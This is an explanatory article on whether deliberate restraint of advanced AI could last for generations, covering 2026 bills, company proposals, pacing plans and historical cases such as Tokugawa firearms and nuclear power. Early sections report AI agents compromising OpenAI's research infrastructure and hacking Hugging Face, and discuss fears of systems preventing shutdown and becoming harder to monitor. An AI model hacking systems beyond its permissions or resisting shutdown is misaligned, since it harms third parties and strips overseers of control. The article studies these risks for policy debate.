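# Durable deliberate restraint on advanced AI: could humanity hold it back for generations?

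## What would count as durable restraint on advanced AI?

Durable restraint on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate halt to its development, or a limit on its capability, that outlasts the generation who imposed it. A law, a treaty or a widespread conviction that nobody should build more capable AI could sustain it. The restraint would apply to AI much more capable than the systems of 2026, so a society could keep using chatbots and translation software for a century and still refuse to go further. No country has achieved such restraint, and people who discuss the idea disagree about whether it is possible or desirable.

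### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Astra. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. Training begins with random weights. A computer uses them to predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this trillions of times. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a broken program, and the computer adjusts the weights based on the score for each attempt.

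A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, if every weight is used in every prediction. A model with one trillion weights trained on twenty trillion fragments of text would need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only large data centres full of specialised chips can do that much arithmetic in a few months. Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute or through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute.

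Training produces a file of weights. The file is very expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Stopping the next training run therefore does nothing about the files that already exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work of developing these models into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing the run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next).

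### Why some people fear superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, including persuasion, planning and the design of further AI. Alignment is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A developer could build a superintelligence that is not aligned, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet reliably tell from a system's weights what produced that behaviour. A system may do what people want in every test but act differently in situations the tests did not cover.

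With the systems of 2026, people can usually notice a problem and step in. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The models had also hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The fear is that a future system could foresee a shutdown and prevent it, and that its developers might not get a second attempt.

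Anthropic describes a more gradual way to lose control. If models build their own successors, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one model to the next, growing more frequent and less understood. The company says models might instead discover alignment methods that people have missed, and it counts this among the questions it is least certain about. OpenAI's leaders warned in November 2026 that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

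The campaigner Andrea Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. President Trump, by contrast, dismissed fears about the technology's risks as "a hoax", Ghaffary reported.

### Three tests

A halt counts as durable restraint if the technology is attainable, people choose not to build it, and their choice outlasts the generation that made it.

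Attainability is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can prove that superintelligence is possible without building it. If it is impossible, a treaty against it could last a century without restraining anything, and the signatories might never find out. But people can judge whether well-funded developers would keep getting closer if nobody stopped them. Anthropic reports that every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, with no bend so far. This is a developer's assessment of its own products, and it is better evidence that people could build something well beyond the models of 2026 than that they could build superintelligence. A cap on capabilities slightly above today's level would therefore almost certainly restrain something, while a ban on superintelligence alone is less certain to.

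Restraint is deliberate only when somebody could build the technology and declines because of what it might do. A country that lacks the money or the chips is not restraining itself. Some cases fall in between, as when regulators demand proof of safety that no company can supply, and the companies give up. If officials and voters keep the rule because they want that result, they are choosing restraint. If nobody has looked at the rule for years, the halt is closer to an accident, and the first government to notice the benefits it is forgoing may drop the rule.

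Thirty years is a reasonable minimum for how long a halt must survive. By then, most of the officials, executives and scientists who agreed to it will have retired. Their successors, who did not live through whatever frightened them, will have to decide for themselves whether to keep it. A law's stated duration does little to determine how long it lasts. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, but if Congress passed it, any later Congress could repeal it. A moratorium (a legal halt on a defined kind of AI development) that runs for only five years would meet the thirty-year minimum if legislators renewed it six times in a row.

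### Plateau, collapse, pause and pacing

Several futures without superintelligence fail at least one test but can look like restraint for years.

In a technical plateau, developers keep trying to improve AI but stop making progress. Anthropic suggests that extra compute could bring smaller and smaller gains. More data and compute might also fail to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would wait for a new idea. Or chip factories and power grids could be the limit. Anthropic considers a plateau unlikely but cannot rule it out. Someone living in 2060 might struggle to tell a plateau from a well-kept ban, because in both cases the best AI would be thirty years old. But unlike a plateau, which a single discovery can end, a ban needs constant enforcement and can end because people change their minds.

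A civilisational collapse would not count as deliberate restraint. If a war destroyed the chip factories and scattered the people who knew how to run them, advanced AI would be out of reach, but nobody would have decided that it should be. Restraint could begin later if the survivors' descendants regained the ability to build such systems and chose not to build them.

A pause is a halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called on frontier laboratories to stop developing powerful new models for six months. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development*, tens of thousands of people signed it and no policy followed. Even if every laboratory had complied, the halt would have fallen far short of the thirty years required for durable restraint. OpenAI's two-week pause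 in the summer of 2026 was narrower. It covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company meant to release, while other research continued.

Conditional pauses are harder to classify. Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met. Suppose a pause is to be lifted once scientists have solved alignment, but fifty years later they have not, and each generation has upheld the condition. The people who set the pause never meant it to last, but it now counts as durable restraint, because durability depends on how long the restraint lasts and whether people keep choosing it.

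Pacing means slowing AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, sets out a specific version. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once developers crossed a threshold, but not before, incentives would move computing power and staff out of that work and into either spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hoped in September 2026 that the industry would slow down. According to Anews, the limits that OpenAI proposed that November could rise as safeguards improve, which makes them closer to pacing than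 to a lasting ceiling. People who favour pacing generally expect much more capable AI to be built eventually and want its development to be more orderly, while people who favour durable restraint accept that it may not be built within a lifetime.

### What a halt can cover

Restraint can apply to the scale of training, to research, or to deployment. A limit on scale forbids training runs above a certain size but leaves scientists free to look for better methods. A limit on research restricts that search, for example by forbidding certain experiments or the use of AI agents to design new models. A limit on deployment lets developers build a system but forbids them to release it or use it for certain purposes.

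For superintelligence, a limit on deployment alone is the weakest of these restraints, because the system would already exist and a thief or a new government could run its stored weights. The word "deployment" can also mislead, since developers use their models inside their own laboratories, where a ban on public release would not apply.

Anyone setting a limit on AI also has to consider how the resources it frees will be used. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The share that went to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI calls the pattern consistent with substitution,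 and its staff described finding other uses for chips that they could no longer use on Astra. This evidence covers only one week at one company, but a thirty-year ceiling on one class of models would free far more chips and talented people for other work, some of which might lead back towards the capabilities that the ceiling was meant to restrict.

### What could hold it in place

Domestic laws and treaties are the most familiar means of restraint. For example, the United States, China and several dozen other states could ratify an agreement in 2032 that caps the training compute of any single model. Each state would write the cap into its criminal law, and inspectors would visit the data centres. In 2065, a finance minister who was in primary school at the signing would learn that the cap costs the economy a very large sum and still vote to keep it.

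A taboo is a shared norm that makes an act unthinkable or shameful, so that most people do not weigh its benefits. It works without inspectors. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster in the 2030s, and over the following decades people come to see work on stronger systems much as doctors see experiments on unwilling patients. In 2070, a gifted student with access to enough chips thinks of a way to build such a system, feels embarrassed by the idea, and tells no one.

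One dominant power could also impose restraint on everyone else. For example, a government might control nearly all production of advanced chips by 2040 and forbid anyone, including its own laboratories, to train a model stronger than those it already has. Its leaders may fear misalignment or a rival with a better model, and their successors might still maintain the ban fifty years later. This halt would pass the test of choice even though billions of people had no say, because those able to build the technology would be declining to. If the government secretly kept training stronger models, the arrangement would be a monopoly rather than restraint.

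Real arrangements would probably mix these. If nobody believes in a treaty, it depends entirely on its inspectors, and a taboo without a law behind it cannot stop a single capable person who does not share it.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

A halt imposed in late 2026 would interrupt AI research that AI systems had already begun to do themselves. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to company figures cited in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic counted Claude as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that the company measured. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*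 points out that this figure measures how much work the staff hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Restraint therefore means stopping something under way, or reversing it. Stopping would leave the models of 2026 running, and Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities never rise above that level. Its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of one project. A government that wanted only to stop would still have to decide whether existing models may go on doing AI research. Reversing would mean deleting weights, or taking agents away from researchers who have reorganised their days around them. At OpenAI, for example, several teams held office hours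 where colleagues could bring broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team no longer holds them.

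## Who proposes lasting restraint, and what would end it?

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress, campaigners and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits on advanced AI. Their proposals can sound alike, but they would end in different ways and so lead to different worlds fifty years later. Only a repeal would end a permanent ban. A moratorium that ends when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe could last five years or five hundred. A ceiling that rises whenever safeguards improve may never hold anyone back for long. A company that waits before using each new model is still building the next one during the wait.

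### Permanent bans

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause could end within a few years if the department wrote the rules quickly, so only the ban could be a durable restraint.

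The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The first version, in the one-page summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered any system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September they had dropped the word "match", and the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

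Dropping that one word could have changed what was illegal on the first day. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that roughly equals human reasoning. If he was right, the earlier wording could have covered Astra, and the new department would have had to supervise its destruction. The later wording leaves more room for such a model, although somebody would still have to decide how many domains count as "most" and which humans to compare it with.

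Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. No regulator could test for that directly, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities. Roll Call reports that the bill lists some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and bans systems that have them. The listed abilities include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

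People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that a court action would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business permanently.

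Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled both chambers. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won the November midterm elections. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

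Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That is weaker than the bill's wording, and probably closer to what many supporters of a permanent ban believe. They can want a law with no expiry date and still expect later generations to reconsider it.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has sponsored a bill with the same aim. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described the American and British bills as signs of a growing movement. A bill from an individual MP seldom becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time.

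ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti runs, argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. His colleague Alex Amadori writes that people will survive superintelligence only if governments restrict its development, not just its deployment, globally. A ban is appealing partly because regulators would have less to judge than under a licensing system. They would still have to judge whether a system is superintelligent, which is hard, but they would never have to judge whether a superintelligence is safe while a company with billions of dollars at stake insists that it is.

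ControlAI has not always asked for a permanent ban. *A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan by Miotti and his colleagues, sought to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. That would fall short of durable restraint unless governments renewed the ban. Some people who share the group's fears think a ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call he favoured "a more measured approach".

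### Moratoriums with a condition

In March 2023, shortly after an open letter asked for a six-month pause, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that six months was far too little. He called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model and lower the cap over the years to offset algorithmic progress.

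Yudkowsky wanted the indefinite moratorium to last only until people knew how to build superhuman AI without it killing everyone. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that time. His lower estimate is therefore about thirty years, which would just qualify as durable restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, has since drafted a treaty to forestall superintelligence. He has suggested that people might use the delay to make themselves more intelligent.

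The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much shorter and has far more signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a separate American bill, quotes this demand.

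Governments would need both broad scientific consensus and public support to lift the ban, and they could easily get one without the other. Suppose that by 2055 nearly all specialists think they could build a safe superintelligence, but most voters still oppose it. The prohibition would stay, but the reason for it would have changed from danger to public preference. Alternatively, voters might be impatient for new medicines while a third of the specialists still objected. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether two thirds is a broad consensus, so a government that wanted to lift the ban could choose its own panel of scientists.

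The data-centre bill has a condition that is much easier to meet than a scientific consensus. It would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. According to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), members introduced the bill in the House on 24 June 2026, and it went to committee. Congress could pass a weak safety law and declare the condition met, so the moratorium might end without anyone having learned how to make AI safe.

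The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have described a wait that would continue even after alignment was completely solved. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of its potential) to a low level and keep it there. It would then enter the "long reflection", in which people work out what kind of future is worth aiming for before doing anything they cannot undo. MacAskill develops the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The reflection could take centuries, which both consider a modest delay compared with the length of the future it might improve.

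Both philosophers propose the long reflection as a restraint on irreversible choices, not a ban on AI, and people could use quite advanced AI throughout. But building superintelligence might well be an irreversible choice, even if the system worked perfectly. If a government in 2045 owned a superintelligence that did exactly what its leaders wanted, scientists would have met the safety condition in the 2025 statement. But the leaders could still use the system to entrench the moral opinions of 2045 permanently, much as a ruler in 1700 with the same power might have entrenched slavery. Someone who took the long reflection seriously would want to hold the system back until people were much surer of their values.

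It is also the hardest condition to recognise as met. Philosophers have argued about the good life for well over two thousand years without settling the question, and neither book proposes a body that could declare it settled. MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal that societies might approach, but he doubts they will fully achieve it. For policy, the long reflection is mostly a reason to keep a ban after the fear of misalignment has gone.

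### Ceilings that rise

On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers have aligned it perfectly. The limit would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grew. Developers would also have to show, at each of a series of capability thresholds, that their safeguards were good enough to go further.

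For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can follow what a model is doing. They say models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The proposal builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November. According to Anews, he asked developers to agree in advance which monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

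OpenAI proposes using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. At each point in a test document, the model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. If the fragments that actually come next were given probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one eighth would score 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely fragments each time.

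Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. It takes little computation and gives a single number. But that number changes with the test document and with how the developer divides text into fragments, so companies would need to agree on both. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because it could make a model much better at hacking or planning without improving its predictions of text. The limit is also supposed to be relative to human ability, but no point on the perplexity scale marks where that ability ends.

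The proposal gives no figure for the first limit and does not specify who would set it, check compliance or punish a company that exceeded it. It also does not explain how to measure growth in human capabilities. If education or medicine made people more capable, the limit could rise even though nobody had got better at controlling AI. Altman conceded in the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that "the details will matter a lot". He and Brockman leave society to decide how far AI should exceed people, but they do not propose a way to make that decision.

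As written, this is a plan for building superintelligence in stages. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity lose control of its future, and they ask every frontier laboratory to commit to the same. If monitoring never improved enough to pass the first threshold, and every developer kept that commitment, the ceiling could stay where it was for generations. The plan would then work much like Yudkowsky's moratorium, except that his cap on computing power would keep falling.

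Competition makes lasting restraint unlikely without a law. OpenAI complains that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories kept to similar standards. A thirty-year pause would put a company at a far greater disadvantage.

### Pacing without a halt

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he came to this view in September because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believed that with the models of 2026, even an extra year or two of alignment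 research before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Next, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He also supported restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, to stop it from overtaking during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

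*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up published on the same day as OpenAI's post, outlined principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a company finished training a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day version as an experiment.

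In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much delay this would cause. He assumed that the longer waiting period, 90 days, would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model, which he considered generous. His median estimate was a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. These figures come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Even so, the delays would have to be about a hundred times longer than he estimated for a 90-day wait to amount to durable restraint.

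The waiting period could nonetheless stay in force for a century, but it would delay each model only briefly and wouldn't keep any capability out of reach. That would change if the agency used its power to extend the wait. If officials lengthened it to ten years and then lengthened it again, a law meant to slow development would become close to a ban on using AI to build better AI.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

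The first reason applies only to a pause that some countries ignore. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everybody, and suspects that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei's case against such a pause has to rest on the other two reasons. The benefits of the technology are a much stronger reason to oppose a thirty-year pause than a three-year one, because a longer pause would delay them more. But they are not a sufficient reason on their own, because people would enjoy them only if the technology turned out to be safe.

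Much therefore depends on how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Durable restraint would sacrifice a great deal for little added safety if a year or two of extra work were enough, but a 90-day wait would be nearly useless if the work took decades. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei is so confident, or how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, even with AI to help, and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow for it. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race.

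The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, whereas Amodei was offering to slow to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

### Washington and Beijing

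The American government opposed nearly all of this. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. He also said the United States was winning an AI race against China. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said, but he may have meant AI in general. In the same speech, he announced that official documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake.

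That week he received President Xi Jinping of China in Washington. Sanders urged the two leaders to agree on limits that included a ban on superintelligence, while Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. The leaders settled on less than either Sanders or Khanna had asked for. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. Reuters reported in September that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

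A hotline can help two governments respond after an AI system causes trouble, but it does not limit what either may build. On 1 December, Lifland still described a slowdown agreement with China as something for the United States to negotiate. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. His bill would start with the domestic pause and require the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban.

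| Proposal | Scope | What would end it | Who may lift it | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States | Repeal | Congress | Bill introduced in September 2026, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Developing the most advanced AI in the United States | Safety rules from a new federal department | The department, by issuing its rules | Part of the same bill |
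| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence in the United Kingdom | Repeal | Parliament | Bill, not law |
| ControlAI | Developing superintelligence anywhere | Twenty years, in its 2024 plan | Governments | Campaign proposal |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Large training runs worldwide | Knowing how to build superhuman AI safely | Not specified | Magazine essay |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | Open statement |
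| Data Center Moratorium Act | New AI data centres in the United States | A law that protects the public from AI's dangers | Congress | Bill introduced in June 2026, not law |
| Long reflection | Irreversible choices, possibly including superintelligence | Enough confidence about what to aim for | Humanity, by no set procedure | Philosophical proposal |
| OpenAI's limits | AI capability relative to people | Each limit rises with better safeguards or more capable people | Not specified | Company proposal |
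| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model | Expires by itself; an agency could extend it | Outline for a law; Anthropic is trying 14 days |

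## Which powerful technologies have been held back for generations?

Proposals to restrain AI are too new for anyone to know how long the restraints would last. Restraints on some older technologies have lasted for decades, and two research projects have searched the history of technology for such cases with AI in mind.

### Finding the cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies have turned down powerful technologies. His examples include Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. He has listed about 160 candidate cases, but says that many need much more analysis and that his ratings of how strong each restraint was and how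 well it transfers to AI are subjective.

Maas includes delays with almost any cause. For example, English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Nobody had decided to hold the sawmills back, so this would not count as deliberate restraint. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if everyone had rationally pursued their own interests.

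AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Its researchers brainstorm, ask around and search the literature for cases, then pick a promising one and work out how much value somebody gave up and why. By October 2023, according to its list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, they had investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The list also included genetically modified crops and the use of nuclear explosions in construction as plausible but uninvestigated cases.

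A technology that few people wanted can look like one that people chose to give up. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But electric cars also had heavy batteries and little range, which would have hurt sales anyway. AI Impacts' definition should exclude such cases, but it is hard to apply. Korzekwa (2023) says in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the biggest reason to doubt the group's own cases is that nobody knows who could have captured the gains. For example, approving a covid vaccine two months earlier could have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it.

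Maas worries about the opposite mistake, that his list could be far too short because successful restraint leaves few traces. Histories mention weapons that nobody built only briefly, if at all. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if its developers gave it up because it was dangerous.

Neither project counts the times that people tried to hold back a technology and failed. It would be very encouraging if 160 restraints had survived out of 200 attempts, but not out of 20,000. The cases can show that restraint is possible and give some clues about what makes it last, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

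### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Maas's survey includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. According to a summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), Japanese weaponry was arguably ahead of Europe's by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for over 200 years. Perrin hoped their example would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons.

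Historians of Japan have mostly rejected this account. In an article also called *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) collects their evidence that guns remained common. In 1687 the villagers of one domain had more than 1,000 firearms, while its warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a large uprising in 1637 and 1638, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but a new lord gave them back in 1639. The rules that Perrin's followers cite mostly restricted who could carry swords in public, to distinguish warriors from everyone else. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) describes how villagers used their guns mainly to scare or kill animals that damaged crops.

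From 1607, Japan's shogunate restricted gunmaking by requiring gunsmiths to move to one town and get approval for every order, according to lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. The shogunate's commissioner approved almost no orders except the shogun's own. The historian Conrad Totman thinks guns went out of style because the wars had ended, while Alexander Astroth thinks the government deliberately shut the industry down. The lord of Sendai evaded the restrictions by secretly sending craftsmen to learn the trade and setting up a hidden gun works that ran until the nineteenth century, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a Japanese government text.

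Japan's restrictions on guns were closer to a cap than a ban. People kept their matchlocks, an early type of musket, long after Europeans had replaced theirs with better designs. The restrictions lasted while the country was at peace and one government, the shogunate, dominated its rivals and kept most foreigners out. They failed in the 1850s after American warships arrived, and the shogunate urged the regional lords to make the guns it had restricted for two centuries.

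### Nuclear power

The United States has never banned nuclear power, but for decades it made new reactors too expensive to build. In *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts explains that regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies have completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia, where work started in 2013.

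To estimate what America lost by holding back nuclear power, Heninger imagines that it supplied a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, in place of coal. With better regulation, he thinks nuclear power could be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Gas has already displaced much of America's coal, so the incentive to expand nuclear power is weaker than the coal figures suggest.

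It is also unclear whether anybody intended this result. Heninger doesn't know whether activists used regulation to stop the industry or whether regulators had no reason to care if plants got built. Korzekwa points out that officials get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well. That incentive can keep a restraint in place long after the public has stopped paying attention.

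Germany made a clearer choice. Angela Merkel's government decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants cost $3.4 billion a year in higher operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was worth about $0.2 billion.

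Italy comes closest to durable restraint. Its voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and all four of its plants had shut by 1990. A government elected in 2008 said the decision had cost more than €50 billion and planned new reactors. In 2011, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan, including many who had been too young to vote in 1987. But they voted three months after Fukushima, so nobody knows whether they would have rejected it without a second disaster. In 2025 the Italian cabinet approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back.

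American restraint on nuclear power is weakening too. Technology companies are now working with startups that develop small reactors, as well as buying power from traditional utilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). No single company had much reason to fight for new reactors when the main benefit was cleaner air for everyone, but a company that needs electricity for its own data centres has good reason to.

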